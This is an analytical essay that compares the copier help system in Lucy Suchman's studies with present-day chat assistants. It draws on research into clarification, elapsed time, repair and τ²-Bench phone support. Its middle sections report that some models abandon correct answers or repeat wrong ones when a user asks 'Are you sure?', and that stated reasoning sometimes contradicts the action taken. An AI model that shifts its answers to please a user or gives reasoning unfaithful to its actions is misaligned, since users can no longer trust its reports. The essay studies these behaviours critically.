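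In her 1986 talk, Suchman complained that Weizenbaum denied that his program, ELIZA, was intelligent but still called what it did conversation. She was more interested in whether the two sides could discover and repair a misunderstanding, which neither ELIZA nor the copier could do. She thought computers in particular invite people to credit them with intentions because they react at once to what the user does, increasingly work through language, and have hidden inner workings. The easiest way to predict what such a machine will do is to assume it has sensible purposes, and when it shows one human ability, people tend to credit it with the rest.

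One remedy Suchman raises in her report is for designers to show users how the machine differs from a person. This might not be enough, since ELIZA's users still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after Weizenbaum explained how it worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. But a plain statement might well correct a mistaken belief about what a machine's sensors can detect, which is different from feeling close to it. A line on the copier's screen saying that the machine could not detect a document on the glass would have ruled out S1's theory, though she would still have had to find the cover.

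## A false alarm and an unnoticed error

The pairs who closed the wrong cover kept getting the same instruction, which eventually made them look at the copier more closely. Suchman describes two other kinds of breakdown that gave users fewer clues. In a *false alarm*, the user does the right thing but is mistaken about what should happen next, so a normal result looks like a failure. In a *garden path*, a mistaken idea leads the user to do the wrong thing, but her action meets the program's requirement and the copier continues, which seems to confirm that she was right. The program detects no problem in either case.

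### "We only got one?"

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. As with the journal, they first had to copy the pages one at a time to make a single-sided master. They put the first page on the glass, closed the cover and pressed Start. Sequence XXV shows what happened next.

| User's actions not available to the machine | User's actions available to the machine | Machine's effects available to the user | Rationale |
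|---|---|---|---|
| | The users select Start | One sheet comes out; a new display tells them to slide the document cover to the right | The first page of the master is finished, and the users need to take the original off the glass |
| S2 says they are supposed to have five copies and have only one; S1 looks at the output and agrees | None | The same display | The same |
| After a long pause, S1 asks, "What do we do then?" Both study the display | None | The same display | The same |

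The users believed that pressing Start would give them the five copies they had asked for. The program had a job for five copies and a finished first page, which was what the plan called for at this point. Suchman concludes that the users wrongly blamed the machine for misunderstanding them, and that the machine failed to detect the users' actual misunderstanding.

S1 was asking for a remedy. By "then" she meant "given that we asked for five and got one". The only answer available was the instruction to slide the cover to the right. This was the correct next step, but it made no sense as an answer, because opening a cover does not fix a job that has gone wrong.

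Two pieces of information would have cleared this up. The program could not detect the users' complaint, which is in the first column of the table, and the users could not see the explanation in the fourth column, that this sheet was the first page of a master.

The designer had tried to give the users the explanation before they began, in an on-screen overview of both stages of the plan. The instruction to press Start also specified that this would produce "a copy", in the singular. Suchman remarks that the overview evidently didn't work, and that the program couldn't correct the users' idea of the procedure later because it had no access to their continuing confusion.

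The journal pair did get a chance to correct a misunderstanding. In Sequence XVI, they have just copied their first page when S2 wonders about getting the copies on both sides. S1 tells her that this comes later. "We're just getting the originals to stick up here," she says, meaning in the document handler. S2 replies, "Oh, you're right, you're right." Both pairs were using the same system at the same stage of the same plan, and someone in each had lost track of how the stages fitted together. But in the journal pair, S1 had understood the plan and could tell from what S2 said that S2 had not. S1 was as new to the copier as S2, so correcting the misunderstanding didn't take an expert.

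The other pair's alarm did no harm at first, and they went on to finish the master. But nobody had corrected their idea of the procedure, and it caused trouble later on the same tape, in Sequence XVII. To explain why they had only one copy, they had decided that the copier would produce the other four by itself. They read out the display, including an instruction to lower the handler, and waited. After eleven seconds without any copies, they wondered whether they should start over, and guessed that they would have to do the whole procedure five times, which would have given them five single-sided masters.

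They only had to lower the handler to move the program on to the second stage. They had read the instruction aloud but hadn't acted on it. Suchman suggests that lowering the handler looked to them like tidying up after the task was done.

The wording was partly at fault. Most of the copier's instructions included a reason in brackets, so users knew that they were sliding the cover to the right "to remove the original". The instruction to lower the handler gave no reason, although it was the one these users most needed explained. They did get past this step, because in a later excerpt from the same tape they are using the handler and the screen displays an instruction to collect their copies. Suchman does not print the part that would show how they did it.

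### "So it made four of the first?"

The garden path comes from a different tape. Two people wanted four one-sided copies of a loose document. Suchman's discussion implies that it had three pages. The copier displayed an instruction to place all the originals in the document handler with the first page on top, and a note that the handler would feed each sheet automatically. Suchman finds no evidence that the users read this. The table covers their actions in Sequences XXVI to XXVIII.

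| User's actions not available to the machine | User's actions available to the machine | Machine's effects available to the user | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 has more pages still to copy | S1 puts one page in the handler | The instruction to press Start, to produce four copies | The document is loaded |
| S1 hunts for the Start button until S2 points to it on the screen | S1 selects Start | Four copies, then the instruction to remove the originals | The printing is finished and the users should empty the trays |
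| S1 asks, "So it made four of the first?", looks at the display and says okay | S1 takes out the page | The instruction to remove the copies | The handler is empty, so the copies come next |
| S1 holds her second page over the handler and asks whether the display says to put it in yet | S1 puts the second page in | The instruction to remove the originals again | There is a document in the handler |
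| S1 says she has moved the original and put in the second | None | The same display | The same |

S1 believed that she had to copy the pages one at a time, as on earlier copiers. The program registered a document in the handler, a request for four copies and four copies delivered. S1 pressed Start to make four copies of page one, while the program treated this as an instruction to make four copies of whatever was in the handler. The copier's behaviour fitted both interpretations, so nothing prompted S1 or the program to stop.

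Suchman traces the problem to the word "all" in the loading instruction. The instruction had to suit any user with any document, so the designer left each user to supply the particular pages. The program accepted whatever arrived in the handler as "all" of them, so it counted one page out of three as a complete document.

Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the mistake when S1 asked her question, since people don't call a page "the first" unless there are others. A helper could also have seen the other pages. S1 looked at the screen for an answer, which was a chance to correct her, but it showed only that the copies had been made. The message was brief enough to fit her theory, and she took it as a yes.

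When she held the second page over the handler, she was still looking to the display for confirmation. Her "yet" shows that she was unsure only about the timing. Then she put the page in without waiting to be told. As far as the program could detect, this undid her last action, because the handler held a document again. The program went back to the previous instruction, as it did when users closed the wrong cover.

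The instruction to remove the page S1 had just put in should have strongly suggested that something was wrong, but she read it as a description of what she had done. She began to say that she had removed the original, corrected this to "moved", and added that she had put in the second. She now took "remove" to mean moving page one out of the way to make room for page two. She thought her turn was over and the copier should start printing, but the program required her to empty the handler before it would continue.

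By this time S1 had pressed Start, taken a page out and put another in, so the original mistake was three actions back. Suchman observes that when users finally discover this kind of trouble, its source may be difficult or impossible to reconstruct. The instruction that stopped S1 concerned the second page, so it gave her no particular reason to reconsider how she had loaded the first. If she had emptied the output tray before picking up page two, she could presumably have run each page as a separate job, left with three piles to sort by hand, and never discovered the mistake.

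For this reason Suchman considers garden paths the deeper kind of trouble. The pair who got one copy instead of five had noticed that something needed explaining, though they were wrong about what it was. S1 grew more confident with every normal response. Unlike the pairs who closed the wrong cover, she was right that the program had accepted what she did.

### Counting the pages

Suchman grants in a footnote that it is easy to imagine the copier testing for more than one page in its handler, but she says this doesn't change the basic point. An observer learns what the users intend from their talk, and a test is a substitute for listening to it. She adds that some versions of the problem will be easier to test for than others.

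The test Suchman imagines would not have been much use, because a rule requiring more than one page would stop everybody with a one-page letter. The program needed the number of pages this user meant to copy. The opening form included a question about roughly how many images there were, but Suchman does not report this pair's answer. If they answered three, a program that counted sheets could have detected that two were missing and displayed a question about them, without access to the users' conversation. This is a better version of the objection than the one Suchman considers, but the check would still have failed if S1 had answered one, as she might have done if she thought of each page as a separate job.

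The loading instruction was already clear, but S1 doesn't seem to have read it, so clearer wording would not have helped. In Suchman's view, people turn to instructions when they have a problem, and someone who thinks she knows how to load a copier doesn't have one. Suchman suspects this accounts for much of designers' usual complaint that people ignore instructions. But S1 did read the next display, and she looked at the one after it to check her guess. If a line there had told her to load any remaining pages all together, she would have seen it, and that might well have been enough.

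No sensor could have prevented the false alarm. The program already had every relevant fact about the copier and lacked only the fact that two people expected five sheets of paper at that moment. A line on the display after the first page could have prevented it by explaining that this sheet belonged to the master and that the five copies would come later. The program could have shown this line to everyone, whether they were confused or not.

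Burke's instructors did much the same when they had no feedback from their apprentices, explaining more than most people needed. But every extra sentence makes the screen longer for users who don't need it, and S1 had already skipped a fairly short screen.

So the objection holds for these two breakdowns. A designer who had watched the tapes could probably have prevented both with a sheet counter and two or three well-placed sentences. Suchman's answer is stronger as an explanation of how the designer would know what to write. The designer would learn to explain the master just after the first sheet comes out, rather than in an overview beforehand, from hearing somebody complain at that point. How much this matters for a copier depends on how many different ways its users can misunderstand it. A patient designer could deal with a dozen common misunderstandings in a year or so, but the recordings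 don't show whether there are a dozen or several hundred.

Duguid distinguishes practical failures of computers, which more computing power will cure, from failures that come from a mistaken idea of the task. He warns that the steady growth of computing power has made it easy to pass off the second kind as the first. The copier suggests that people can also make the opposite mistake, since its failure to count pages was a practical shortcoming that could be wrongly taken as evidence about what machines can never do.

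If the copier had had a microphone, S1's question would have moved from the first column to the second. The program would still have had to work out that "the first" implied other pages, and that this mattered because of how she had loaded the handler. Suchman's footnote deals only with picking up what the user says, which is easier than understanding it. She addressed understanding in her 1986 talk, where she argued that computers' difficulties with language suggest that it is part of a more general competence in dealing with other people, rather than a separate skill that one can add to a machine.

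She also said there that designing such machines is less about simulating conversation than about "engineering alternatives" to what conversation does. On this view, a sheet counter is a good thing to build, and the designer goes wrong only by believing that it lets the program understand what the user is doing.

### Trivial between people, "fatal" at the copier

Suchman concluded in 1985 that misunderstandings that people would easily detect and repair face to face became "fatal" between user and machine. The word alludes to a 1974 paper by Brigitte Jordan and Nancy Fuller, whose title describes trouble among people talking in a lingua franca as "non-fatal". Such speakers presumably have many misunderstandings, as did the users at the copier, but Suchman found that user and machine lacked a way to resolve them.

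"Fatal" is a bit strong. The pair with one copy went on to use the document handler, and two of the pairs who closed the wrong cover eventually found the right one. But user and machine could not repair the trouble together, so the users had to diagnose it entirely by themselves, from displays written as if nothing were wrong.

Conversations between people can also be very unequal. A patient knows far less medicine than a doctor and usually has less say in how the conversation goes. Suchman argued in her talk that such inequalities rest on ordinary conversation, which both people still share. The patient can say "Sorry, I thought you meant the other tablets", and the doctor will know how to respond, but the copier's users had no equivalent way to clear up a misunderstanding.

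A more serious objection is that the study used beginners. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, a critique of Suchman and others from the standpoint of traditional cognitive science, argued that trying to make computers transparent at first contact "seems bound to fail", because people don't interact effectively with anything, including each other, without learning. This suggests that the copier tapes mainly record the first half-hour of learning a skill. Someone who has made a master and run it through the handler once is unlikely to be alarmed by a single sheet again.

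That is probably right about the false alarm, but the garden path is harder to dismiss. People learn from mistakes when they can tell they have made one, and S1's first attempt produced four good copies and no sign of an error, so she was learning the wrong procedure. Trouble on first use also counts against a system designed for newcomers, even if practice would have resolved it.

Vera and Simon also complained that Suchman treats plans as fixed sequences of actions, when most plans are strategies that choose each action from current information about the situation. The copier's program, which could skip steps or go back, was already a modest example of such a strategy. Its next instruction to S1 was sensible, given the information that a document was in the handler. A more flexible strategy would have needed better information to choose a different instruction.

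Rooksby points out in *Wild in the laboratory* that people sometimes cite Suchman's book as if it were a field study, although its examples come from a laboratory. The setting matters to how we read the word "fatal", because Suchman left her users alone with the copier. In an office, S1 could have asked whoever was waiting behind her, and a colleague who had used the machine before could have told her in about five seconds to put all the pages in together. The tapes therefore show what user and machine could manage between them, which is what Suchman wanted to know.

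The help system was designed to treat the action at the end of each display as a sign that the user had understood it. S1 loaded one page, selected Start and got her four copies without understanding how to load the machine. This one case is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. Whether it is equally unsafe for other machines depends on what evidence they receive and what they can do with it. In an afterword published in 2021, before chat assistants came into general use, Suchman maintained that her argument still held. The copier recordings cannot settle whether it holds for chat assistants, because a chat assistant receives its user's own words and the copier never did.

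## What chat assistants are told and what they ask

A chat assistant starts from its user's words, so it could have resolved some of the copier users' troubles in a sentence. If the pair who wanted five copies had typed that only one had come out, the assistant could have explained that this sheet was part of the master. The copier received none of its users' talk, though Suchman learned more from that talk than from anything else on the tapes.

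Typed messages are different evidence from the talk on the tapes. Suchman's users were speaking to each other, and the camera recorded them reading instructions aloud, guessing, objecting and changing their minds. Someone who writes to an assistant has usually already decided what the problem is, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to it. S1, who fed a three-page document through the copier one page at a time, didn't think she had a problem when she loaded the first page, so she would have had no reason to write to an assistant then.

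### What a message leaves out

Much of what people do about a problem happens between messages. After an assistant recommends changing a setting, it receives the user's next message, but not the menu she opened by mistake, the remedy she tried before she first wrote, or the layout of the room. It may also have no way to tell whether she replied after two seconds or two days.

People make up for some of this by explaining their situation. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) sorted what users did in 1,193 public conversations with AI systems into 57 kinds of request. They found that users share their personal background and circumstances to manage the conversation. But users can only explain what they have noticed and think worth mentioning.

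Suchman's report reviews several studies of people giving instructions under similar restrictions. Barbara Grosz analysed conversations in which an expert guided an apprentice through assembling an air compressor, although the two had only a limited view of each other. She argued that this worked as long as both focused on the same part of the task. For example, someone who did not notice a screw being loosened would not know which one "the screw loosened previously" meant.

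In Burke's experiment with the toy water pump, interaction mattered more than speech. This is encouraging for chat assistants, because a typed chat, like a telephone call but unlike a printed manual, is interactive.

Philip Cohen compared how experts instructed novices by telephone and by keyboard, using the same pump. On the telephone, experts more often asked the novice to identify a part before telling him what to do with it, and they often asked whether a step had worked. At the keyboard, they mentioned the part only in the instruction for using it, unless they and the novice had already misunderstood each other about which part was meant. People criticise chat assistants for asking too little, but human experts also checked less when they had to type, perhaps because each question took longer.

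### What ChatGPT can receive

Chat assistants no longer receive only typed text. In late 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the company's index of help articles, had entries for the following.

| Evidence | How it reaches ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Photographs and screenshots | The user attaches them |
| Documents, spreadsheets and data | The user uploads them or keeps them in a library |
| Speech | The user telephones, talks while driving, or records a meeting |
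| Web pages | The user opens them in the desktop app's own browser, or has ChatGPT visit them |
| Email, calendars, work messages and stored files | The user connects services such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive |
| Bank balances and patient records | The user connects a financial account or a hospital records account |
| Earlier conversations | The user leaves the memory feature on |

The index has no entry for sharing a whole screen, but a screenshot can show the assistant the screen at one moment. Live video, where an assistant accepts it, can show what happens between screenshots.

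An assistant connected to a user's accounts may have her calendar and last month's bank statement but not the position of a switch beside her hand. Most of the information it gets also depends on what she chooses to share. For example, she photographs the part she thinks is broken, so if she is wrong, the photograph may not show the actual fault.

Memory works differently, because the system selects what to use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It doesn't keep every detail or search the user's history for every reply. A list of sources may appear under an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. A user who mentioned her old printer in March can't be sure whether she needs to mention it again.

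Chat assistants' recall is also fallible. ChatGPT scored 82.8% for factual recall in OpenAI's own tests in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

### A constructed chat in four columns

The chat below shows where the evidence would fall in Suchman's framework. It is invented, so it is not evidence of how often assistants go wrong. In the chat, a woman is printing programmes for a school concert.

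| User's actions not available to the assistant | User's actions available to the assistant | Assistant's effects available to the user | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her printer only prints on one side, so she prints the fronts, turns the stack over and feeds it back in | She writes that the back of every page is coming out upside down | Advice to change the two-sided setting from "long edge" to "short edge" | The wrong setting is a common cause of upside-down backs |
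| She can't find the setting. She turns the sheets round one at a time, which also reverses their order | Twenty minutes later, she writes that it worked but the pages are now in the wrong order | Advice to switch off booklet printing, which rearranges pages | She has changed the first setting, so another setting is probably to blame |
| She can't find booklet printing either, and the concert starts in an hour | She writes "never mind, thanks" | A friendly reply and an offer of more help | She seems to have what she needs |

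The trouble resembles a garden path. She wrote truthfully that "it worked", but she meant her own remedy, not the one the assistant had suggested. Her message therefore seemed to confirm that her printer could print on both sides by itself.

The assistant was missing two facts. It could have learned with one question that she had turned the paper over by hand. But she hadn't noticed that she had also reversed the order of the sheets, so she couldn't have reported it if the assistant had simply asked what was wrong. Someone standing beside her might have seen it happen. Asking exactly how she had turned the paper might also have revealed it, but the assistant would have needed some reason to suspect a problem with the stack.

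Suchman could fill in the copier's fourth column from the written procedure. A chat assistant has no such document, so the entries here are only guesses at how a sensible reader would take the messages. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Pütz and Esposito (2024) explain in *Performance without understanding* that at each turn the model receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies, along with standing instructions. A product may add memories and files. The model produces its reply from all this text and from patterns it learned in training.

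This would have spared the journal pair much trouble when the program kept sending them back to a journal they had already copied. A chat assistant's user can write that she has already done that part, and the next reply can start from there. The disadvantage is that nobody has written down how the assistant interprets her messages, so anyone who studies a chat has to infer this mostly from the replies, as the user does.

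### Twenty minutes later

Someone waiting beside the printer would have realised after twenty minutes that the woman was struggling, but a language model gets no information about how much time has passed unless the product supplies the time of each message.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take elapsed time into account. They wrote 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets that change by the second, and used a model to generate 1,864 conversations from them. In each one, the assistant has already looked something up, and the user's last question depends on the result. The assistant can answer from what it found or look again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long delay before the last question, and asked at least five people which response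 was better. They kept the 3,016 cases where the answer was clear.

They scored 18 models on a scale where guessing would earn 50%. Without times on the messages, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because it had almost no information about how much time had passed. But even when every message carried a time, no model scored more than 65%. Most just looked things up more often, including when people thought there was no need. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, so they may have been responding to the number of messages rather than the time that had passed.

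A missing clock was only part of the problem, because the models made little use of one when they had it. A general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and extra training produced large gains in several small open models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The test measures only whether a model looks something up again, not whether it would recognise from a long silence that someone is having trouble.

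Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before acting, but this did not reliably supply the missing fourth column. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of these texts mentioned a specific time from the messages. The reasoning also sometimes contradicted what the model then did. In a quarter of cases, one very small model concluded that it should answer directly and then looked something up anyway. The largest model in the same family did this about 2% of the time.

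### Telling the machine it is wrong

Users of a chat assistant can tell it when it has misread them, which the copier's users couldn't do. Pütz and Esposito examined what happened when people tried this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In one example, the user writes, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot assumes that the violin broke and sympathises, without asking which object the user meant.

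Pütz and Esposito then tried several alternative replies. When the user wrote that she hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle broke, the chatbot apologised and got the story right. When she mentioned small pieces of glass without pointing out the mistake, it switched to the bottle and didn't acknowledge the change. When she wrote that "the other thing broke" and mentioned the glass, it apologised and gave suitable advice, but now described a bottle being dropped.

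They conclude that such a chatbot can take part in repair without understanding what the repair is about. They say it reuses the user's wording and is right only by accident, so the user does the real work of repair. A few short examples can't establish this. GPT-3.5 lost track of a detail in one muddled retelling, but people do that too, and the mistake doesn't make the correct retelling an accident. In practice, the chatbot switched from the violin to the bottle every time, a better result than the copier's users got from "We did that."

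Another of their examples is more worrying. The user asks whether 9791 is a prime number, and the chatbot wrongly says it isn't, on the grounds that 97 times 101 is 9797. When the user asks "Are you sure?", it changes its answer to prime. When the user asks whether it is sure now, it returns to its first answer and repeats the same irrelevant calculation.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tried this on a much larger scale. They gave five models about 5,100 short mathematical problems, roughly half of which had no definite answer. They then followed up by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the particular answer was correct, or suggesting that it should be 36, which was never right.

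GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 98% of their correct answers to solvable problems, whichever follow-up they received, while a DeepSeek model kept only 57% after "Are you sure?" But GPT-4o also repeated around three-quarters of its wrong answers and corrected only about 5–10%, whereas the DeepSeek model corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that each model is unreliable in a different way.

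The test is hard because "Are you sure?" gives no indication of what is wrong, or even whether anything is. The model is in much the same position as the copier's users when an instruction reappeared and they had to guess whether to repeat the action or correct it. A real user who has spotted a mistake can usually say more.

The problems without a definite answer are more relevant to the woman with the printer, because the model had to notice that something was missing. Even the best model handled only 45% of them acceptably in its first reply. Models often mentioned the difficulty and then gave a number anyway. An automatic classifier, which was right about three-quarters of the time, found such a mention in 70% of Claude's unacceptable replies. The instructions to mark the final answer in a box probably encouraged models to give a number. Still, a model that has pointed out the missing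 information could ask for it instead.

### How often assistants ask

*Grounding* means establishing that something said has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in three collections of conversations. Two contained real chats with OpenAI models, one through ChatGPT-style services (WildChat) and the other through Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, one person played the assistant and helped another with set tasks. A model labelled every message, and three of the researchers checked its labels against their own for 30 conversations.

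| Share of messages | Chats with a language model | Chats with a person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant supplies more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. They base this on a comparison between assistants and their own users, who have a different role and must make sense of long replies. In MultiWOZ, the people who played assistants clarified no more often than the models did. The models may still have clarified too little, because MultiWOZ's users had well-defined tasks and may have left less unclear. Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the collections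 make direct comparison difficult.

The rest of the table is stronger evidence of a problem. Users corrected the models six times as often as they corrected a person, and nearly half of the models' messages contained more than the user had asked for. Burke's instructors over-explained when they had no feedback, but the chat assistants over-explained even though they could have asked for it.

In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages showed signs of trouble, such as a correction or a rephrased request. When one did, the chance that the user's next message would too rose to 30%. About 11% of sessions were new attempts at something the same user had tried within the past half hour. Starting again removes the confused conversation, but also the evidence that the first attempt failed, unless a memory feature restores it.

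These logs came from older models. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, using a benchmark called VagueBench. They took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request was "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first version replaces "summarize" with "work on" and keeps the rest. The second is just "Help me work on this article".

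GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6% of the first kind and 10.8% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked in 8.8% and 8.4% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2.4% and 3.6%. Two human judges who reviewed a sample of 100 thought that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question. The benchmark doesn't cover GPT-6, which OpenAI has since introduced in ChatGPT.

The human figure is too high a standard because the judges saw the complete request beside the vague one, and people who can see what is missing tend to think it worth asking about. One of the vague requests is "Palo Alto Japanese food", and the complete version specifies a business dinner at about $120 a head, preferably in a private room. A short list of restaurants would be a good reply to the vague version, and the user could then mention the private room. But an assistant could probably do little that is useful with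 "Help me work on this article" without asking.

### Evidence the assistant could have had

The models can ask questions, since a question is just another message. Zhang and colleagues gave one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, an instruction that encouraged questions. The share of vague requests it asked about rose from about 2% to 38% for the first kind and 47% for the second, but it also began asking about 43% of the complete requests. After training on examples of useful and useless questions, the same model asked about roughly 90% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones. Its final answers also matched the complete request better. The simulated user in these tests answered every relevant question, and real users would probably give the model less information.

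Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, argue that models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film. When they asked ten older models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the models the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so about 5% of the time.

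The first result is weaker than it sounds because most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions even if it can't tell them from clear ones. Even so, the gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is large. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models answered more accurately but asked even fewer questions. The same could happen with the files and connected accounts that assistants now receive, since a folder of documents may make a request look answerable without settling what the user wants done with them.

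Both teams suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards models for answers that look helpful straight away. Neither tested this directly, but Zhang and colleagues trained a model to ask questions, which is consistent with that explanation.

Models do ask more in some settings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on office tasks that take a model many steps. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. These figures aren't comparable with the share of single requests that prompt a question, because a long task offers more occasions to ask. But they do show that asking rarely, as models do in chat, isn't a fixed property of language models.

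### Feeling understood

Some products, including OpenAI's deep research feature, now ask questions before they start work. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how such questions affect the people who answer them. They had 180 participants use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Each participant saw three, two of which broke one of the requirements in the brief. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself, then recommended one that suited her answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

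People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent less time reading the reply (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted more of the sound replies too. Because the replies followed whatever preferences people had just given, the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a reply that fits.

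The assistant's questions seem to have reassured people, much as a new display did at the copier, especially about the subjects the questions covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

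## Repairing a phone through chat

The questions in the shopping experiment were about preferences people already had, but an assistant that helps someone repair a device often has to ask for facts the user must check, such as whether a card is in its slot. Only the user can touch the device and see what happens. Repair by chat is the closest modern counterpart of the copier's help system, except that the assistant has the user's words and no sensors.

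*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of help. Several of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In an earlier test, τ-bench, assistants changed airline bookings or shop orders for a customer who only talked. In the new part, the assistant works for a telephone company, and the customer has a faulty phone and must carry out steps on it. The customer is also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the original experiments, and follows written instructions for the role.

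### Two sets of controls

The assistant and the customer each have tools that the other cannot use. The assistant has 13 for reading and changing the company's records, for example to look up a customer or switch on roaming for a line. The customer has 30 for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. With these, the customer can, for example, check the status bar, switch airplane mode on or off, or take out the SIM card and put it back.

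Barres and colleagues describe this setup as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several players acting on a world that none of them can fully observe. The state consists of the company's database, the condition of the phone and the history of the conversation. On each turn, one player either sends the other a message or uses a tool, which may change the state but returns its result only to the player who used it. Access is therefore asymmetric, and the assistant learns what the phone displays only if the customer reports it in a message.

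Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that fix it and a check that it is gone. A program combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and Barres and colleagues selected 114 of them, with between two and nine faults each. The customer complains of no service, bad mobile data or picture messages that won't send. The program confirmed that every task could be solved, but only once all the fixes were in place.

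At the end, the test checks the simulated phone and the records, such as whether the phone has service. In the telecom tasks, only this check counts, so it doesn't matter how well the assistant explained anything. Like the copier program, the test looks at the final state and ignores how the phone got there. But the assistant never receives the result, so it has to decide from the customer's messages whether the phone works.

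### John Smith has no service

In the paper's worked example, airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The table shows the chat from the complaint to the repair.

| Point in the chat | What the assistant has directly | What it has by report | What it asks the customer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer complains | Nothing about this customer | The phone has shown "No Service" for hours | A phone number or other identification |
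| He gives his name and number | John Smith's account is active | The same complaint | Whether airplane mode is on, and whether he has any signal bars |
| He checks the phone | Nothing new | Airplane mode is on and there are no bars | To switch airplane mode off |
| He switches it off | Nothing new | Airplane mode is off, but there is still no signal | To check the SIM card |
| He checks the card | Nothing new | The phone doesn't recognise the card | To take the card out and put it back |
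| He does so | Nothing new | The phone has full signal | Nothing, and the chat ends |

After the second row, everything the assistant learns comes from the customer. When the customer reports that the first remedy didn't restore the signal, the assistant can move on to the next possible cause.

When the customer checks for airplane mode, the phone returns a list of ten settings, and the second line gives the SIM card's status as invalid. He passes on only what the assistant asked about, so the assistant learns of this second fault two exchanges later. The omission does no harm here, because the assistant asks about the SIM card next anyway, but it might not have known to ask about a less obvious fault.

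### With and without a customer

Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer. The assistant received a short ticket describing the problem and what would count as solving it, and it operated the phone itself. GPT-4.1 succeeded in about 52% of attempts when working alone and 34% when it had to work through a customer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were about 67% and 42%.

The ticket for John Smith's phone contains little that he doesn't say in his first two messages. The faults and the phone's functions are the same in both versions, and the manual differs only in wording. So the comparison isolates fairly well how much performance drops when the model has to get information and act through somebody else. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination, but the simulated customer's errors may account for part of it. The team checked 50 telecom conversations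 by hand and found three in which the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success. If that rate is typical, such errors could explain up to six of the 18 points that GPT-4.1 lost.

The larger problem in 2025 was working out what to do. GPT-4.1 failed 66% of the time when it worked with a customer and about 48% of the time when it controlled the phone directly. For o4-mini, the figures were 58% and 33%. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks "over pure reasoning capabilities", but judging by their figures, most of the failures would probably have happened without a customer.

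In a third version, the assistant received the correct sequence of actions in advance and only had to get the customer to carry out his share. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, especially o4-mini, so diagnosis was part of the difficulty. On long tasks, the advantage of working alone shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20. This is probably because the models almost never completed tasks of more than seven actions with a customer, so their scores could hardly fall further, and not because communication gets easier.

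### From 34% to 99%

These results are now out of date. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* listed two models, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, at 99.1%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The old figures still circulate. For example, the plain-language summary of *τ²-Bench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference held in July 2026, gives 34–49% as the best that current assistants can do.

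A model that solves 99% of the tasks by guiding a customer could gain at most one percentage point by operating the phone itself. So for the best models, the drop in performance that Barres and colleagues measured has almost disappeared, at least with this customer and this phone.

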